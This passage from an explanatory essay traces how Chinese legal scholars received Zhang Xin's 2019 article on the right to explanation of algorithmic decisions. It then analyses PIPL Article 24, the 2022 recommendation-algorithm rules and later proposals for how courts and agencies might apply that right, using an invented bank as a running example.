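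Shen doubted that disclosure prevents much harm, even where it is possible. The Heartbleed security flaw went unnoticed in public code for two years. Courts, by contrast, dealt with music piracy through file-sharing software by asking who was liable for the copying, and in the end paid little attention to how the software worked. Shen argued that prevention makes sense when it costs less than the harm, and that for complex algorithms it usually costs too much. The law should therefore concentrate on accountability afterwards, with transparency playing a supporting role in some cases.

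Much of this does not affect the right to explanation in Zhang's article. The refused borrower wants reasons for a decision the bank has already made, and does not need the source code. Shen even counted explanation among the after-the-fact tools when discussing seven principles that the Association for Computing Machinery, an American professional body, had published in 2017. Zhang and Shen disagree mainly over impact assessments, which are done before any harm occurs.

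Both sides have cited the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software failed. Shen took the crashes as proof that transparency cannot prevent such failures. But An pointed out that the pilots' manual had never mentioned the software, so the crews could not work properly with a system they did not know existed. An's reading fits the facts better, because crashes involving an undisclosed system are poor evidence against disclosure. Still, the pilots needed a clear page in the manual, far less than the full disclosure Shen opposed.

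Liability after the fact works best when the harm is large and traceable, as with a crash, and worst for the small, dispersed harms that worried Zhang. Publicity can partly make up for this, as it did with Meituan, and An adds that Facebook closed features such as facial recognition after public anger over privacy. But a famous platform attracts publicity more readily than a regional lender does.

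Xu and Cheng's survey found majority support for both approaches. When asked how to avoid the risks, 60.12% of respondents wanted companies to assess the safety of their algorithms more thoroughly and 58.12% wanted stronger legal liability. A Chinese article published in English by CSIS, a Washington think tank, similarly combines regulation, individual rights and liability according to the type and severity of the harm.

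There is also a practical reason to combine them: creators who assess a system before using it leave documents that others can rely on later, as *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* points out. If the borrower sues the invented bank two years after the refusal, the bank may have changed its table of points several times. The court will need to know which version the bank used and what it knew about that version's errors, and it can find out only if someone wrote this down at the time.

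## How Chinese legal scholars used the article

Zhang published at least three other articles on governing algorithms between 2019 and 2021, and several scholars who drew on Zhang's work cited those instead of the one on the right to explanation.

A 2021 article in Jishou University's social science journal cites Zhang's 2019 article. Its reference list has 30 entries, mostly on China's social credit system, credit scoring and the right to explanation. Zhang's article is third, just after a study of the right in the social credit system. Chinese journals usually number references in the order in which the text first cites them, so the author probably cited Zhang near the beginning, when introducing earlier work. The list alone doesn't show which claim the citation supported or whether the author agreed with it. The author also cited five other Chinese articles about the same right, all from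 2018 to 2020.

In *算法"黑箱"的成因、风险及其治理* (roughly, "The algorithmic black box: causes, risks and governance"), Tan Jiusheng and Fan Xiaoyun (2020) cited another of Zhang's 2019 articles, about moving from a crisis of algorithms to trust in them, for the observation that the United States builds accountability by setting up special bodies. They wrote that Recital 71 of the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation, without mentioning that recitals are not binding, and wanted Chinese law to protect such a right too. They did not use Zhang's finding that the GDPR contains only a weak version of this right, which would have made Europe a less convenient model.

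In *算法行政的风险场景及其法律规制* (roughly, "Risks of algorithmic administration and their legal regulation"), Hao Zhibin (2023) borrowed a metaphor from one of Zhang's 2021 articles, in which algorithmic administration gives government an "expansion slot" for connecting to commercial and social platforms. Hao used it to build a three-way model of government, platform and citizen. But Hao based the discussion of the right to explanation directly on the statute and cited no scholar there.

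Wang Bin (2023), in *自动化行政中算法的法律控制* (roughly, "Legal control of algorithms in automated administration"), cited Zhang's 2021 article on impact assessment, as An did. Wang Bin agreed that neutral experts should examine a system before an agency uses it and keep checking it afterwards. On explanation, Wang Bin relied on the American scholar Cary Coglianese rather than Zhang. On this view, an agency has to show that the results are reasonable by stating the system's purpose, how it generally operates and how the agency tested it, but need not describe exactly how the algorithm works.

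These are too few articles to measure Zhang's influence. A plausible reason why scholars writing in 2023 would cite Zhang on assessments and not on the right to explanation is that Chinese statutes already included that right, so they could cite the law instead. Detailed rules on assessment were still missing, as An noted, so an article on how to design them remained useful.

### What China enacted

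China's legislature passed the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) on August 20, 2021, and it took effect on November 1. Under Article 24, anyone who uses personal information for automated decisions must keep the decisions transparent and the results fair, and must not set unreasonably different prices for different people. Organisations that use such decisions to market products or push content must offer an option not based on personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse. The third paragraph of Article 24 contains the right to explanation, which applies when an automated decision has a major effect on a person's rights and interests. The person can then demand an explanation, and can refuse to let the organisation decide by automated means alone.

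Article 24 avoids two of the faults that Zhang found in the GDPR. The duty to explain is in a binding article, next to the right to refuse, so it doesn't have to be inferred from a recital and several other provisions. Its scope also looks wider, because the word "only" (仅) limits the right to refuse but not the right to an explanation. If a clerk at the invented bank signs off every refusal, the bank might still have to explain them. A company could answer that the clerk made the decision, since the PIPL defines automated decision-making as a program analysing people and making decisions about them. But that argument is harder to make than under a text containing the word "solely".

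The law's remaining fault is that it doesn't define a "major effect" or set out what an explanation must contain. For this reason, An called Article 24 too general and abstract. Hao was more satisfied and thought that Article 24, read with the law's provisions on openness, the right to know and the explanation of processing rules, already gives the right a clear outline. Both descriptions are fair, because a borrower can see that the right exists, but neither the borrower nor the bank can tell from the statute how much the bank must disclose.

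Article 24 also differs from Zhang's proposal to scale explanations to an algorithm's place in society, because its only threshold is the effect on the individual. A video platform with 300 million users may never make a decision with a major effect on any of them, in which case Article 24 would give them no explanation.

Separate rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 1, 2022, fill part of this gap. According to the Chinese commentary that CSIS published, they require platforms to tell users conspicuously about an algorithm's basic principles, purpose and main operating mechanisms. Together, the two sets of rules resemble Zhang's scale, with a general notice for everyday recommendations and an individual explanation for serious decisions.

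The resemblance is not evidence that Zhang influenced the law, and no other evidence shows that the drafters used the 2019 article. The legislature's first draft, published in October 2020, already included rights to explanation and refusal. The 2021 article from which Hao took the "expansion slot" discusses that draft, so it came too late to be the source of the clause. The 2019 article came early enough, but so did the GDPR and most of the other Chinese articles on the subject.

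The government was also less sure about transparency than the PIPL might suggest. An noticed that official guidelines of September 2021 and the consultation draft of the recommendation rules called for algorithms to be transparent. The final version of the rules only "encourages" platforms to make their rules for ranking and recommending more transparent. Notifying users remained compulsory, but An considered the fines for failing to do so low.

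In *Regulation of Algorithmic Decision-Making in China* (2024), Wang Menglu described a system scattered across many laws and standards. Besides the PIPL and the recommendation rules, it includes laws on cybersecurity and data security, interim measures on generative AI, and a non-binding central bank standard for evaluating the security, explainability and accuracy of financial algorithms. Wang Menglu wanted specific requirements for the data behind automated decisions, audits of algorithms, and stronger enforcement by both regulators and private parties.

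Data quality also matters for explanations, because a bank with inaccurate records can clearly explain why it refused someone it should have accepted. Wang Menglu reports that in the first quarter of 2022, 21 Chinese banking institutions received fines totalling 87.6 million yuan for problems with data governance and reporting, such as giving regulators inaccurate or incomplete data.

### Who may ask, when and for what

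Before 2021, Chinese authors who wanted a right to explanation had to argue for creating it, as Zhang did. The law settled that question in 2021, and most of the work shifted to defining the right's conditions and content, which Zhang had listed in 2019 as a task for China. Some of the older dispute remained, and in 2023 An observed that the right had met strong opposition from practitioners and scholars.

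Ben Zhaoqing (2024) took up both questions in *算法解释权:赋权争议、适用逻辑与适用机制* (roughly, "The right to algorithmic explanation: the dispute over granting it, and the logic and mechanism of applying it"). Ben defended the right as a way to open the black box, but argued that Article 24 had left its structure unclear. To make the right usable, Ben proposed specifying who may request an explanation, when they may request it, and what it must cover.

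The example of the invented bank shows why each of these questions needs an answer. Suppose the bank refuses a loan because of the guarantor's credit record. The refusal affects the borrower, but a full explanation to the borrower would reveal the guarantor's debts. Article 24 gives the right to "the individual" and does not specify how to handle a decision that involves two people.

Article 24 combines two rights that people need at different times. The borrower needs an explanation after the bank refuses the loan, when there are reasons to give. The right to refuse an automated decision is most useful before the decision is made, but the borrower can use it then only if the bank has announced that software will decide. The general duty of transparency in Article 24's first paragraph could require such a notice, although not explicitly.

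The European debate over whether to explain a system or a particular decision also arises over what the explanation must contain. Article 24 ties the explanation to a decision with a major effect, which favours giving reasons for the particular result. A bank could still argue that a general account of its scoring is enough, because the law requires only that it "explain" (说明).

Ben's three questions correspond closely to Zhang's second proposal. Ben shows less sign of agreeing with Zhang that explanations should vary with the setting. In the abstract, Ben concentrates on commercial decisions and doesn't mention varying the explanations given for them.

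### A test for the courts

Liu Binhua and Zhao Chenchen worked at the Changning District People's Court in Shanghai, Zhao in the division that hears commercial internet cases, so they might have had to apply Article 24 themselves. In *算法解释规则的司法续造与审查* (2024; roughly, "Judicial development and review of the rules on algorithmic explanation"), they argued that the provision's vagueness had left courts without consistent standards for reviewing explanations. They wanted judges to develop the missing rules and proposed a four-element test.

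| Element | What the court would examine | A question it might ask about the invented bank |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Whether the effect is "major", with distinctions between different stages | Does it matter that the borrower could get the same loan elsewhere at a higher rate? |
| Content | Whether the explanation is lawful and reasonable, and where its limits lie | Must the bank disclose the 90 points for a late payment, or only that the payment counted? |
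| Standard | How much explanation the setting requires | Should a refused mortgage get more detail than a refused store card? |
| Liability | What ordinary civil liability provides | What does the bank owe if it gave no explanation and the borrower paid more elsewhere? |

The third element matches Zhang's view that explanations should vary with the setting. But Liu and Zhao's test is stricter than a true sliding scale, because it would reject any claim that fails the first element, even one the company could easily answer. Under Zhang's approach, a decision with a small effect could still earn a short explanation.

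A scale that judges apply afterwards also leaves companies uncertain. The bank would learn how much it should have told the borrower only after losing a case. Published judgments could gradually reduce this uncertainty if enough people sue.

The liability element may discourage claimants. The PIPL helps them by requiring an organisation that has harmed someone's rights in personal information to prove that it was not at fault. But ordinary civil liability compensates for losses, and it is hard to put a price on not knowing why a bank refused a loan. If the explanation would have revealed a misfiled late payment, the borrower can point to the higher interest paid to another lender. If the refusal was correct, the borrower may have lost nothing a court can measure. In both cases, an order to provide the explanation would be more useful than damages, because the borrower could then correct the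 file or change what counted against them.

Zhang Qingbo's 2025 article, *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应* (roughly, "Digital regulation by government: legal risks and responses"), cites no work by Zhang Xin. An, Hao and Zhang Qingbo all discuss Article 24 without reporting a judgment that applies it. The Nanjing lawyer's suit against Pinduoduo came before a court of first instance on January 17, 2022, less than three months after the PIPL took effect. Yet the press report that An cites said the suit alleged fraud, and the company publicly answered that its page could display only a limited number of digits.

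Wang Bin recounts two earlier traffic cases, both lost by the drivers, that show what a claimant may face. In one, police penalized a driver named He Kai for sounding a horn, which a device in Shanghai had recorded. He Kai, who knew something about acoustics, argued on appeal that the sound waves in the photograph did not match the car's horn. In the other, police in Xinmin gave Gao Bin the maximum penalty for speeding. Gao calculated a lower speed from the times on the photographs and an estimate of the distance, and submitted academic papers on errors in radar measurement.

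The judgments date from 2019 and 2016, so neither could apply Article 24. Both drivers, He and Gao, had already seen the evidence, and one had relevant training. An explanation limited to "the system recorded a violation" would have given them nothing new. They needed to know how the device linked a sound or a speed to their car, and its error rate. A court that used Liu and Zhao's content element could ask the police for that information.

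### Government offices and platforms

For government decisions, Zhang Qingbo would drop the requirement that a decision have a major effect before it must be explained. Chinese administrative law already requires agencies to give reasons when they impose a penalty or refuse a licence, whether or not the effect is major. It would be odd if an agency could avoid this duty by letting software decide. Zhang Qingbo therefore wanted the system to send an explanation before any unfavourable decision, without waiting for a request. The explanation would set out the algorithm's purpose, the factors and their weights, and how they led to the result in this case, in language an ordinary person can read. The person could then object, and an official would have to review the objection if asked.

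This goes well beyond Wang Bin's general account of the system. A driver would get individual reasons even for a small fine, which might seem excessive if only the stakes mattered. Zhang Xin also named the field of use as a criterion, and a government office's power to punish is a good reason to treat its field differently. Zhang Qingbo did make the right to refuse depend on the stakes, limiting it to decisions that cost more than a set sum, stop a business from operating or bar someone from an occupation.

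Hao saw a difficulty with refusing automated fines. If a driver cannot refuse one, the fine may be unlawful under Article 24. If the driver can, an official's second decision may conflict with the rule against fining someone twice for the same act, especially if the official sets a different amount. The problem seems manageable, because the driver has only one fine to pay if the second decision replaces the first, and an agency can avoid the question by offering a human decision before it issues any fine.

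For public uses, Yang likewise dropped the requirement of a major effect. Yang justified this by drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of the public sphere, arguing that protecting basic rights should come first in public settings, while private ones call for a balance between efficiency and fairness. Yang's test for private uses stays close to Article 24 but also requires a legal relationship with the decision-maker.

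Yang comes nearest to Zhang's idea of social embeddedness when discussing platforms, which are the hard case. The private test would decide who may claim an explanation, so a courier who works through a delivery platform could ask why the software cut their orders, but a passer-by could not. Basic rights would then also limit the platform's power over the courier, and courts could adjust how far and how strongly those rights apply. The duty could therefore grow with a company's power, so a dominant platform might owe its couriers more than a small firm with the same software. Under Yang's approach, someone would still have to decide when a platform has become powerful enough.

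Ben, Liu and Zhao, and Yang credit no earlier legal scholar in their abstracts, so their similarities to Zhang can only be treated as parallels. The similarities would be weak evidence of influence anyway because, as An remarked in 2023, analysing algorithms by type and setting had become popular among Chinese legal scholars. Liu Ye's proposal from the same year, which sets different standards for medicine, recommendations and finance, fits that description as well as Zhang's does.
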